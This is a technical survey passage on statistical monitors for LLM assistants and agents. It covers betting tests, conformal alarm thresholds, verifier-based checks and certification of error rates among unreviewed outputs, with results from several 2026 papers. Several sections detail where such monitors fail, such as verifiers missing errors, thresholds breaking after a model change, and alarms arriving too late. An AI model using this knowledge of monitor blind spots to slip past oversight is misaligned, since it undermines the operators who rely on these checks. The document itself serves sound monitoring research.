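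In a betting test, by contrast, the gambler can skip turns without a label, and the bets stay fair if the decision to label a turn uses only information that the calibration hypothesis already takes into account. Labelling only escalated turns therefore preserves the 5% limit on false alarms, but the test can never detect overconfidence among released outputs. With audits, the test can detect it, but more slowly. At 60% accuracy and 90% stated confidence, the gambler needs about ten labels, which takes about 40 turns if a quarter of turns are labelled. The 5% limit no longer holds if the bookkeeper labels only the entries that look wrong to her, because her suspicion adds information that the stated confidence did not include.

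### Tests with overlapping outcomes

Late labels cause a separate problem for betting tests. Suppose the first ten entries all concern the same supplier, and the assistant states 90% confidence on each. There is a 90% chance that it has understood the supplier's business and all ten entries are right, and a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. No label arrives before turn 11, so every stated confidence was correct given what anyone knew at the time.

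One bet by the gambler from the first section, with factors of 4 for a wrong answer and 2/3 for a right one, is fair. Two bets on this supplier are not fair together, because their expected product is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 2 instead of 1. There is a 10% chance that the entries are wrong, in which case the wealth reaches 64 after three labels and triggers a false alarm. This is twice the allowed probability of a false alarm. The ordinary product would still be fair if the errors on pending turns were independent, but errors in agent runs tend to cluster.

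Arnold and colleagues handle this for weather forecasts made several days ahead. For a lag of h turns, they split the bets into h sequences, so that within each sequence one outcome is known before the next forecast. They then average the wealth from the h sequences. The expected value of this average is at most 1 at any turn chosen in advance, but it can exceed 1 at a turn chosen after looking at the latest labels. For example, if the first label shows that the supplier's entry was right, the other nine bets are certain to lose, and a gambler who stops immediately avoids those losses.

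*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* gives the general reason, which is that each sequence is fair only relative to its own information. In that paper, Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, propose applying functions called adjusters to each e-process before averaging, and prove that adjusters are in a certain sense necessary. Arnold and colleagues describe three options for lagged forecasts:

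- After deciding to stop, wait for the next h − 1 outcomes and include them. With a lag of ten, this takes nine more turns.
- Multiply the current wealth by the smallest factor that any pending bet could produce. For the bet above, that factor is 2/3, so the average wealth must reach 30 instead of 20. A bet that risks losing nearly everything makes this correction very costly.
- Average the highest wealth that each sequence has reached, and divide by e × log h, where e is Euler's number. With a lag of ten, the average must reach 125.

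All three options lose power because gains in different sequences no longer multiply. Before the last turn of a 40-turn session with a lag of ten, the first 30 labels have arrived, or three per sequence. Even if all 30 entries are wrong, no sequence's wealth can exceed 4³ = 64, so the third option can't raise an alarm. The second option could, but if the assistant is 60% accurate from the start, the expected average wealth is only 8. With immediate labels, the same gambler would typically raise an alarm after ten turns.

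Learning how to bet from past labels is even slower. Grob and colleagues used the third option for inflation forecasts up to 12 months ahead. When they tested ranked forecasts, they placed no bets on the first ten outcomes of each sequence. Under the same rule, with a lag of ten turns, the gambler would place no bets during the first 100 turns.

### Labels that come after the session

If every label arrives after the session ends, methods that rely on that session's labels can't adapt during it. Two sessions could look identical to a monitor, with the same receipts, replies and stated confidence, even though the assistant's entries are all right in one and eight of the last 20 are wrong in the other. Any rule would then have to treat both sessions the same way. Unlabelled scores help only if they differ between sessions with accurate entries and sessions with errors.

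Labels can still improve later sessions. If they arrive 40 turns late and the bookkeeper carries one threshold through 250 sessions, Wang and Simeone's bound is 0.002 + 0.0041, or about 0.6 percentage points. As with immediate labels, the bound applies to an average over good and bad sessions. The delay is measured in turns, so a service that handles 40,000 turns a day and gets its labels a day late has a delay of 40,000 turns. The second term of the bound then takes about 100 days to fall to 1%.

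The other option is a verifier, a model or program that scores an output without human help. Its verdicts arrive immediately, so every method in this section can use them as labels. But the guarantees then apply to the verdicts rather than the true labels. If the adaptive update keeps the miss rate measured by the verifier at 10%, and the verifier fails to detect 30% of real misses but never reports a miss that didn't happen, the true miss rate is 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%.

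A betting test has to allow for both the errors the verifier misses and the correct entries it flags. Suppose the verifier misses 30% of wrong entries and flags 5% of right ones. At 90% accuracy, it flags 11.5% of entries, so a test of whether the flag rate exceeds 10% would eventually raise a false alarm. The operator has to test against 11.5% instead. When accuracy falls to 60%, the flag rate rises only to 31%, and the best bet takes about 22 turns to detect the change instead of ten, but only 20 turns remain after the drop.

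The verifier can also get worse during the session, for instance if it reads the same long context as the assistant and accepts the same early mistake. If it overlooks 60% of wrong entries from turn 21 on, it flags 19% of entries, and detection takes more than 120 turns.

Random audits can measure these errors, even if the results arrive only after the session. The operator starts from the verifier's count and uses the audits to correct only the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier finds four of the five misses among the released sets in the earlier example and raises no false flags. With 25% audits, the standard deviation of the estimated total falls from 3.9 to 1.7 misses. Audits from past sessions can also show how often the verifier fails at late turns, which the operator needs to know before using its verdicts in the next session.

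## Alarms calibrated on complete past sessions

A verifier's scores are correlated from turn to turn and often change as the context gets longer, which breaks the assumptions of most of the tests described so far. The operator can avoid this problem by comparing whole sessions instead of turns. This requires a set of completed past sessions, each labeled as a success or failure. The new session needs no labels while it is running.

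### One number per session

Suppose a verifier gives every turn a risk score. The operator can then set an alarm threshold as follows.

1. Take n past sessions that succeeded and note the highest score in each.
2. Sort these maxima and use the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold.
3. In a new session, raise an alarm at the first turn whose score exceeds the threshold.

A session raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so a single comparison covers all turns. With 19 successful sessions and α = 5%, the threshold is the largest of their 19 highest scores. By the ranking argument from the first section, the highest score of a new successful session exceeds this threshold with probability at most 1/20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5% over the whole session, however many turns it has.

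The argument assumes that successful sessions are exchangeable with one another, but makes no assumptions about the turns within them. The bound still holds if one error causes the next. It also holds if scores climb steadily during successful sessions, because the threshold is set from past maximum scores, which include the same climb. Failures can become more common without affecting the bound, since the threshold depends only on successful sessions.

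Dividing the 5% allowance across 40 separately calibrated turns, as in the first section, would require at least 799 successful sessions instead of 19.

The verifier in the previous section flags 70% of wrong entries and 5% of right ones. Let the risk score be the number of flags so far, and suppose the bookkeeper's sessions succeed if the assistant stays 90% accurate throughout. If verdicts are independent, 8.2% of successful sessions get at least eight flags in 40 turns and 3.5% get at least nine. With enough past sessions, a 5% limit therefore sets the alarm to go off at the ninth flag. If accuracy drops to 60% at turn 21, the alarm goes off in 49% of sessions, and about half of these alarms come in the last five turns. A score that gives recent flags more weight might react sooner, and the same three steps would calibrate it.

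The past sessions must have run without interference. If an alarm stops a session, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Recalibrating only on the sessions that finished would leave out the highest maxima, lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. An operator can avoid this by letting a random share of sessions continue after an alarm and giving those sessions extra weight in the recalibration, as with the random audits described earlier.

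### Combining the scores of a session

Many verifiers output a probability that the session will succeed. Raising an alarm when this probability falls below 1% does not control the share of successful sessions that trigger false alarms, even if the verifier is perfectly calibrated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a verifier assigns a success probability of 0.5% to 99,000 sessions and 50% to another 1,000. Both probabilities are accurate, so 495 sessions succeed in the first group and 500 in the second. The alarm goes off for the whole first group, which includes about half of all successful sessions.

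E-valuator instead asks how much more typical the scores are of failing sessions than of successful ones. After turn t, it computes the density ratio

M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t),

where S₁ to S_t are the verifier's scores so far, p₀ is their probability density in failing sessions and p₁ their density in successful ones.

For example, suppose the verifier flags 40% of turns as doubtful in failing sessions and 10% in successful ones. If its verdicts were independent, each flagged turn would multiply the ratio by 4 and each other turn by 2/3, like the gambler's bet in the first section. But a verifier that flags an entry at turn 12 will often flag it again at turn 13, because the entry is still in the context. If this repetition is equally likely in both kinds of session, the second flag multiplies the full ratio by 1, so the same evidence isn't counted twice.

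If the densities were known, the ratio would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms without calibration. No other e-process has a higher expected logarithm in failing sessions. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio. For each turn, a logistic regression uses the scores so far to predict the probability that the session will fail. The estimate is the predicted odds of failure divided by the odds of failure across past sessions. If 20% of past sessions failed and the regression predicts a 60% chance of failure, the estimate is 1.5/0.25 = 6.

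Estimation errors can make the bet unfair, so the threshold is set using the highest ratios in successful sessions that the regression did not use. Sadhuka and colleagues choose it more cautiously than in the three steps above, so that the false alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration sessions.

This stricter guarantee requires more sessions. Even the largest of the n maxima is too low a threshold if all n happen to fall below the true cut-off, which has a probability of up to (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that probability at or below δ requires

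n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

or 59 successful sessions when α and δ are both 5%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never goes off. The overall false alarm rate can still be as high as α + δ, or 10%. To keep the total at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would use α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which raises the minimum to 116. They also reserve half of the calibration data for the regression, so the bookkeeper would need about 232 successful sessions, plus some failing ones.

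The simpler threshold needs only 19 sessions, but its 5% limit on false alarms holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 sessions, there is a 14% chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 10%. With 59 sessions, the simpler rule uses the 57th-smallest maximum and has an average false alarm rate of 5%. The stricter rule uses the largest maximum, which lowers the average to 1.7% but catches fewer failures.

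### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions, with agents that used tools or reasoned step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5 or a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps. The verifiers were fairly weak, scoring a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure in 59% to 70% of pairs.

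E-valuator kept the average false alarm rate below the target on all six datasets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, with a false alarm target of 40%.

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's stated probability, threshold 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, e-process threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
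| Verifier's stated probability, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Only the two calibrated thresholds stayed within the target. Comparing them is not quite even, since the plain verifier stayed much further below it. This is probably because language models asked for a probability tend to repeat a few round numbers, so a slightly lower threshold would have flagged many more sessions.

A false alarm target of 40% is also far above what most reviewers would accept. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping suspicious runs saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the right answers.

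The datasets provide little evidence about within-session drift. Runs were short, and on MATH many alarms came right after the first step, before reliability had time to change. The verifier was probably responding to how hard the problem was for the model. Such an alarm is useful to a reviewer, but it predicts failure at the start of the session rather than detecting a decline.

### A single threshold on the latest score

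Estimating the ratio requires a separate regression for each turn. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) examined whether this effort is worthwhile. Their monitor compares the verifier's latest score with the same threshold at every turn. They set the threshold either by conformal risk control, which limits the average false alarm rate, or by a stricter method that limits the rate with high probability.

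They compared both versions with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model, on harmful replies, and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Power was similar overall, but E-valuator with the calibrated threshold caught the most failures in the conversations, and the single threshold caught the most harmful replies. E-valuator with the uncalibrated threshold of 1/α exceeded false alarm targets of 5% and 10% on the Mistral solutions.

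The single threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong mathematics solutions. The average delay includes only the failures that each method caught, so a method that catches additional failures late can look slower than it is. Even so, the more elaborate test showed no clear benefit. The verifier reads the whole session so far before giving each score, so its latest score may already contain most of the information that earlier scores would add.

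The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. Power was close to 100% on the harmful replies, where the verifier had been trained for that task, but stayed below 80% on the conversations, which used a general safety classifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process reward model for the Mistral solutions with the Mistral model's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation, power at a false alarm target of 30% fell from more than 90% to about 50%. For the bookkeeper, a better checker of entries would probably help more than a better statistical test.

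### A separate allowance for each turn

Risk scores may depend on the turn number, which a single threshold does not account for. If scores rise over a healthy session, the past maxima come mostly from late turns. The false alarm limit still holds, but the threshold is too high to catch many problems early on, such as at turn 5. The operator could rescale scores by turn before taking the maximum, or give each turn its own share of the false alarm allowance.

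*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides an error budget in this way for a related decision. Its method, MiCP, lets a model search for documents over several turns and stop once it has enough evidence. At each turn the model samples 15 answers, and it stops if they agree closely enough. MiCP then returns a prediction set of answers, which may also include "Can't Answer" if the model uses all its turns.

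Stopping too soon does harm only if the right answer has not yet appeared. Let c_t be the share of questions still open at turn t that the model can answer there, and c the share it can answer at any turn. The allowances α_t must satisfy

Σₜ (1 − c_t) α_t ≤ (1 − c) α.

A search over possible allocations then balances the number of turns against answer quality. Across five question sets and three models, coverage was at or above the target in nearly all settings, counting "Can't Answer" as correct when none of the sampled answers is right.

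The reduction in turns varied. With a limit of three turns, Qwen3.5-9B used 1.8 on average on one dataset and 2.5 to 2.7 on the others, while GPT-4o-mini always used all three on Natural Questions. Average set sizes ranged from 2 answers to 43, and a list of 43 answers is little help to a reviewer. The search tries 20 values for each turn's allowance, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of turns. Searching them all is manageable for three turns but not for 40, where the operator would have to fix a simple pattern of allowances in advance.

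### Learning the signal from past outcomes

If no good verifier exists, an operator can train a monitor on past sessions. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) trains one using only each session's final outcome as a label. The monitor uses the actions and results so far to predict whether a session will fail within a chosen number of steps. The tests covered web browsing, customer service, command-line work and other agent tasks.

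Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold on successful runs, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, so this limit holds on average over calibration sets. Averaged over prediction horizons, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. A longer horizon produced earlier alarms but did not always catch more failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, asked for a failure probability without training on past runs, ranked risky moments much less accurately than the monitor. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on new tasks or agents.

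*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns rules that a reviewer can read. A rule might be that the agent has repeated an action and the resulting tool call has failed. The method starts with thousands of simple conditions, which a language model helped propose, and searches for a combination that is common in failing sessions and rare in successful ones. At each step, a bet on whether the combination holds increases or reduces the evidence.

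Chen and colleagues applied the method to a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, which attempted to fix 300 real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing. Only 34 of the 180 had succeeded, fewer than the 59 that E-valuator needs at 5% levels. They therefore use the same runs for learning and calibration. Their guarantee depends on an extra stability assumption, roughly that leaving out one run barely changes how the learned rules behave.

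On the test runs, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful runs. This saved 34.5% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results among finished runs from 18.3% to 21.6%. The false alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 35%.

With the settings that Chen and colleagues report, the learned monitor could not raise an alarm in a 40-turn session. Each step multiplies the evidence by about 1.07 if the rules hold and by 0.77 if they don't. An alarm requires evidence of 100, so it can occur no earlier than step 73, even if the rules hold on every step. This delay is acceptable for coding agents, which often run for hundreds of steps. Shorter sessions would need stronger signals or a lower evidence threshold.

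### How early a failure shows

No monitor can react to a failure before the session contains some sign of it. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of a failed session was to the failure. The sessions came from customer support, appointment booking, charity appeals, tool use and simulated household tasks. Depending on the dataset, only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns received a high rating, and the first highly rated turn came on average 59% to 84% of the way through the session.

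These ratings come from models that were given the whole session, and a weak early sign might still help a statistical monitor. But the pattern matches the long gap between faults and visible symptoms described earlier, and a monitor that reads only the conversation may not detect a fault until the symptom appears.

Baidya and colleagues train their own monitor on final outcomes and give it a setting that trades accuracy against how early it raises an alarm. This setting does not bound the false alarm rate. An operator could obtain that bound by treating the monitor's predicted probability of failure as a score and calibrating the alarm threshold on its maximum in each successful session.

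Some failures leave little time for an alarm. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested monitors on 771 failed agent runs from an outside collection. Of these runs, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure. The main monitor caught 51% of failures when at least nine steps remained and none when three or fewer remained.

### What counts as a successful session

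The guarantee depends on how the operator labels past sessions. If the label records only whether the final answer looked right, sessions with hidden faults enter the calibration set as successes. Huang and colleagues took 265 retail sessions from their customer-service data that had passed the benchmark's final test and checked them against five tool-use rules. They found that 21 had broken at least one. An alarm in such a session would count as false, although the operator may well have wanted it.

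Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, show what a check of final answers leaves out. Let A be 1 if the system accepts a session, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed, such as a search that returned the wrong document. The rate of accepted sessions with any failure is then

E[AV] + E[A(1 − V)U].

Calibration on final answers controls only the first term. Suppose the bookkeeper accepts every session, 5% end with a visibly wrong summary, and another 12% have a plausible summary based on a wrong tax rate. The check measures a failure rate of 5%, but the true rate is 17%.

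ToolChain-CRC labels the whole run as a failure if any step failed. It combines the risk scores S_j of the steps into one score for the run, 1 − Πⱼ(1 − S_j), which is high if one step looks very risky or many look slightly risky. It then compares this score with a conformal threshold to determine whether to accept the run. As with the calibrated alarm, the steps may depend on one another in any way as long as whole runs are exchangeable.

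The score grows with the length of the session. Forty steps with a risk of 2% each give a score of 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%, so a threshold that works for short sessions may reject most long ones. Unlike the alarm threshold, this threshold limits the share of all runs that fail but that the system still accepts, and the system can meet that limit by accepting very few runs.

### Averages and missed failures

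A 5% false alarm rate is an average over all successful sessions. Suppose 10% of the bookkeeper's successful sessions involve unusual businesses, and the verifier raises an alarm in 41% of them but in only 1% of the others. The overall rate is 5%, but clients with unusual businesses are often interrupted needlessly. Calibrating the alarm separately for each group would solve this if each group has enough successful sessions.

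Sadhuka and colleagues' stricter guarantee requires independent sessions, so 59 attempts at the same few tasks would not be enough. The simpler rule needs only exchangeability, but similar sessions still make its threshold less reliable.

A limit on false alarms does not limit missed failures. To limit missed failures instead, the operator can record the highest score in each failing past session and set the threshold low enough to catch most of those sessions. To miss at most 10% on average, the operator needs at least nine failing sessions. With exactly nine, the alarm goes off when a score reaches the lowest of the nine recorded scores.

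The resulting false alarm rate depends on the verifier. In the example with flags, catching 90% of the sessions in which accuracy drops requires an alarm at the fifth flag, but 49% of successful sessions also collect five flags. With this verifier, no threshold gives both a low false alarm rate and high power. None of the bounds in this approach limits detection delay either. Either limit covers the whole session, so an alarm on the last turn counts as a caught failure even though it comes too late to prevent anything.

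### Familiar drift and new drift

Whole-session calibration handles drift well if past sessions contain it. If the assistant usually becomes less accurate as the conversation grows, past scores reflect this. Successful sessions show how high the score can climb without harm, and failing sessions show how it behaves during a damaging decline. The operator doesn't have to know when the decline starts or how fast it proceeds.

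A new kind of drift can undermine the alarm in two ways. An unfamiliar receipt layout might make the verifier give correct entries high risk scores, which pushes the false alarm rate above its limit. Or the assistant might start making a mistake that the verifier doesn't detect. Successful sessions then look the same as before, so the false alarm limit still holds, but the alarm doesn't go off in the failing ones.

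Dubey measured how badly calibration can fail when the model changes. The monitor's threshold was a quantile of the highest scores in healthy runs, much as in the three steps above. Dubey set it on runs by Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on runs by Llama 3.1 8B with matching tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms in 75% of the healthy Llama runs. When a failing run was paired at random with a healthy one, the failing run scored higher 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After recalibration on Llama runs, the failing run scored higher in 88.5% of pairs.

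Changes in tasks and tools have similar effects. Opoku and Banahene tested ToolChain-CRC with an agent that searched public text passages and sometimes used a counting tool. In the second half of the test, searches became less reliable and more tasks needed the tool. The target for the share of tasks accepted despite a failure was 8%. The actual share was 35.5% when the system checked only final answers, and 22.9% when it applied a fixed threshold to the whole run.

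The full method, which also reweights past runs by their similarity to current ones, reduced this share to 5.5%, but it intervened on 86.4% of tasks to do so. The paper counts tasks that receive an intervention as having no loss, so the 5.5% comes entirely from the 13.6% of tasks the method accepted, about 40% of which were failures. After such a change the guarantee is only approximate, because it depends on how well similarity between runs predicts similarity in risk. The agent was a simple pipeline without a commercial language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

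After a known change, such as a model update, the operator should discard the old threshold and collect new sessions. Until at least 19 of them have succeeded, the operator can meet a 5% limit only by sending every session to a person. Unannounced changes are harder to notice, but the operator can look for them by applying the rank-based tests described earlier to the maximum score from each completed session. At best, those tests needed 22 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation. That is too many for one session, but a service with 1,000 sessions a day would complete 22 sessions in about half an hour.

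Some checks need no calibration. Dubey's verification program recomputes an agent's reported total from the tool results and checks that the agent made every required call. On one set of runs, it caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with a false alarm rate of 17%. The arithmetic stays valid when the model changes, so the bookkeeper could keep such a check in place while collecting new sessions. But it can't tell whether an expense belongs under travel or meals, so a verifier or a person still has to judge that.

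## Limiting errors among outputs that no human reviews

To promise a client that at most 5% of unreviewed entries are wrong, the bookkeeper needs a bound on selective risk, the error rate among those entries. A limit on false alarms is not enough, because it does not limit how many wrong entries the assistant releases before an alarm or in a session without one.

### Average risk and selective risk

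Suppose she reviews 600 of 1,000 entries and corrects every mistake she finds.

| Entries | Number | Still wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Released without review | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Suppose a model produces 1,000 entries and 400 are released without review. If 50 of those are wrong and the reviewed entries contain no errors, the average error rate over all entries meets a 5% target, but one in eight unreviewed entries is wrong. If the same 50 mistakes were among only 100 released entries, the average would still be 5%, but half of the released entries would be wrong.

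Khosravi and Huo measured this gap for an earlier method that controls average risk at all times. On simulated data with a 10% limit, the average risk was 4.2% and the selective risk was 14.7%. On MedQA, the figures were 12.8% and 20.6%.

Selective risk alone is an incomplete measure, because a system that releases nothing makes no errors among released outputs. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore tracks both the share of questions that a model answers and the error rate among those answers.

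If future entries resemble past ones, the operator can choose a threshold before the session. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) presents a method for small labelled samples. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the errors among the cases above it and computes the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest error rate compatible with that count. If the limit is allowed a 5% chance of being too low, four errors in 200 cases give a limit of about 4.5%, so that threshold meets a 5% target. With no errors, 59 cases are enough for one candidate and 112 for 15 candidates, which have to share the 5% chance. The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a drop in reliability at turn 21.

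### One bet per threshold

Conformal Selective Acting, the method Khosravi and Huo propose for their hospital example, collects evidence while the system runs and lets the operator keep retraining the model.

1. Give each output a doubt score that is low when the model is confident, and fix a grid of candidate thresholds. The main experiments used 15 thresholds and based the score on how often five sampled answers agreed.
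2. For each threshold, start a bet against the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that the error rate among the outputs it would release is at least α.
3. After each output, get a verdict from the verifier. For every threshold that would have released the output, multiply the wealth by 1 + λα if the output was right and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it was wrong. The gambler chooses λ before the verdict.
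4. Certify a threshold when its wealth reaches a set level.
5. Release the next output if its score is within the most permissive certified threshold. Otherwise, send it to a person.

Right answers now increase the wealth, whereas in the earlier tests for overconfidence they reduced it. With α = 5% and λ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525, so one mistake cancels about 26 right answers. The thresholds share the allowance for false certificates, so with 15 thresholds and an error setting δ of 10%, each needs a wealth of 300.

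The verifier also has to judge outputs that the system holds back, because otherwise no evidence accumulates for thresholds more permissive than the current one. If it judges only a random share of outputs, the guarantee still holds, but certification takes proportionally longer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that has the same target but needs less feedback, because it learns only from a response to what the system did.

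Conformal Selective Acting is most useful when the label for each output arrives just after release but before the next decision. A check fast enough to judge every output before release could block the wrong ones directly.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let N_T be the number of outputs released by turn T and R_T the share of them that are wrong. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the following holds at every turn at once:

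R_T ≤ α + ν_T + c₁√(L/N_T) + c₂L/N_T,

where L = log(1/δ) + log log(eN_T + e). In words, the error rate among released outputs never exceeds the limit by more than an allowance for drift, ν_T, and an allowance for chance that shrinks as the system releases more. The theorem does not give values for the constants c₁ and c₂.

The allowance for chance is unavoidable. Even if a threshold has a true error rate of 2%, there is a 32% chance of at least one mistake among the first 19 released outputs, and one mistake that early puts the running error rate above 5%. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0, δ = 5% and no drift, the allowance is 34 percentage points after 40 released outputs and 2.3 points after 10,000. The bound holds throughout a session, but after 40 outputs it only limits the error rate to 39%, which is of little use to the client.

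The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model and its scores at each turn depend only on earlier information, and each verdict arrives before the next update.
- The error rate among released outputs never falls when the threshold becomes more permissive. The operator calibrates the scores on held-out data to achieve this. The assumption could fail if a user talks the assistant into wrong answers that it then states with high confidence.
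- The most permissive safe threshold does not become stricter between resets, or does so only within a stated drift allowance.

As with other methods that use a verifier, the guarantee applies to its verdicts, not to the true labels.

### The time needed for a certificate

Khosravi and Huo prove a lower bound on certification time that applies to any sequential test. Suppose the true error rate is r, the limit is α, and the test may wrongly certify an unsafe threshold, or fail to certify the safe one, with probability at most δ. The expected number of outputs is then at least

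d(1 − δ, δ)/d(r, α), where d(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For r = 2%, α = 5% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 2.65/0.01214, or 218 outputs that the threshold would release. That is more than five 40-turn sessions, even if the threshold would release every output. The next table applies the formula to other error rates and limits.

| True error rate | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
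|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 | 25 | 12 |
| 1% | 107 | 37 | 15 |
| 2% | 218 | 52 | 17 |
| 4% | 2,352 | 105 | 24 |
| 10% | Unsafe | Unsafe | 72 |

A 40-turn session is therefore long enough to certify only loose limits, and only for very accurate models. The bookkeeper's assistant has a 10% error rate even before the drop, so certifying a 20% limit would take at least 72 entries.

Conformal Selective Acting needs far more outputs than this minimum. At a 2% error rate and a 5% limit, a gambler who knew the error rate would typically reach a wealth of 300 after about 470 outputs. The paper's rule doesn't use the true error rate. It sets λ to the observed margin below the limit divided by (1 − α)², so λ is only about 0.033 here. A right answer then increases the wealth by less than 0.2%, and reaching 300 takes about 5,800 outputs, or 145 sessions. The operator can start the bets on labelled data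 before deployment, but still has to collect those labels.

Certification is much faster at loose limits. In a test on mathematics problems with a 40% error limit, the first certificate came after an average of 70 outputs. When the verifier judged only one output in ten, it came after 705, and the error rate exceeded the limit in six of 20 runs, up from one in 20.

### Certificates that go out of date

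A certificate shows only that the threshold was safe at some point since the last reset, because the null hypothesis being rejected is that it was unsafe for that whole period. In the basic version of the method, certificates never expire, so if the assistant's accuracy drops to 60% at turn 21, the system keeps releasing entries under the old certificate, and about eight of the next 20 are wrong.

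A drop in reliability during one session may hardly change the error rate over the whole stream. Suppose an assistant normally has a 2% error rate and the system releases everything. If the error rate rises to 21% in one session in 25, the expected error rate over 1,000 entries is 2.8%, well within a 5% limit.

A second version of the method cancels all certificates at scheduled times and collects new evidence. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart uses up roughly 100 to 400 rounds. They recommend restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly. Even 200 rounds span five of the bookkeeper's sessions. Restarting every session would send nearly all 40 entries to her, because the method could not collect enough evidence in time.

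Frequent restarts also make later certificates harder to obtain, because all periods share one error allowance. With 15 thresholds and δ = 10%, the required wealth is about 250 in the first period and 2.5 million in the hundredth. Reaching the higher level takes about 2.7 times as many outputs at the same growth rate.

An alarm from another test could cancel a certificate early. The bet against stated confidence typically takes about ten turns to detect a fall from 90% to 60% accuracy, so about four wrong entries would go out before the alarm. The operator could also certify late turns separately, using only turns 21 to 40 of past sessions. At a 2% error rate, this takes at least 11 sessions. It would account for a decline that occurs in most sessions, but the certificate would still average over good and bad sessions.

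### Long streams and small models

Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, using small specialist models with error rates of 5% to 34%. Each test stream repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, and the verifier used the answer key. They counted a violation if the error rate among released answers exceeded the limit at any point after the first 500 releases. A 40-turn session would end long before the 500th release.

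Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in 480 streams. On MedQA with a 20% error limit, it released 39.4% of answers, of which 11.4% were wrong. The adaptive update of Gibbs and Candès released 75.2%, of which 23.2% were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's overall error rate was already 5.0%. With a 5% limit, Conformal Selective Acting released 71.7% of those answers, of which 2.6% were wrong. It released nothing on the other seven sets at that limit.

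In a second group of tests, the models kept learning from their own correct answers. With error limits of 15% to 40%, the method released between 52% and 91% of answers and had no violations in 100 runs. In the mathematics run, however, an error rate counted as a violation only if it exceeded the limit by more than the theorem's slack, so a rate that reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases, against a 40% limit, did not count.

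Selective risk is an average over released outputs. In the same mathematics run, the method released 88% of answers to the easiest problems and 6% of answers to the hardest. Of the released answers to the hardest problems, 49% were wrong.

The tests closest to within-session drift reordered the questions, for example from easy to hard. Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in 16 such settings, while the adaptive update had violations in 15. However, Conformal Selective Acting released nothing in nine of the 16, so only the other seven show that it can release outputs safely under these conditions.

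### A calibration set that keeps growing

Hultberg and colleagues use the term "anytime-valid" for a different guarantee. Their method, anytime-valid conformal risk control, is for an operator who recalibrates whenever new labels arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new case stays at or below α for every size of the calibration set at once. The proof assumes all cases are independent and come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover drift within a session.

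The method chooses the smallest prediction sets whose average loss on n calibration cases is at most α − γₙ. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and α is at most 50%, the safety margin is

γₙ = 1.44√(α(1 − α)hₙ/n),

where hₙ starts at log(π²/(6δ)) and grows very slowly with n. At α = δ = 5%, the margin exceeds the whole 5% target until n reaches 138, so every set before then contains all possible answers. Split conformal prediction needs only 19 cases for its weaker guarantee. With 1,000 cases the margin is 2.5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.9.

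Hultberg and colleagues prove that no fixed sequence of margins can shrink faster than √(log log n/n) and keep the guarantee. With smaller margins, such as those designed for one fixed calibration size, the miss rate will certainly exceed the target eventually if recalibration continues forever. In simulations, many runs with the fixed-size margin exceeded the target, while most runs with the new margin stayed below it throughout. The other experiments involved image classification, and none measured escalations or errors among released outputs.

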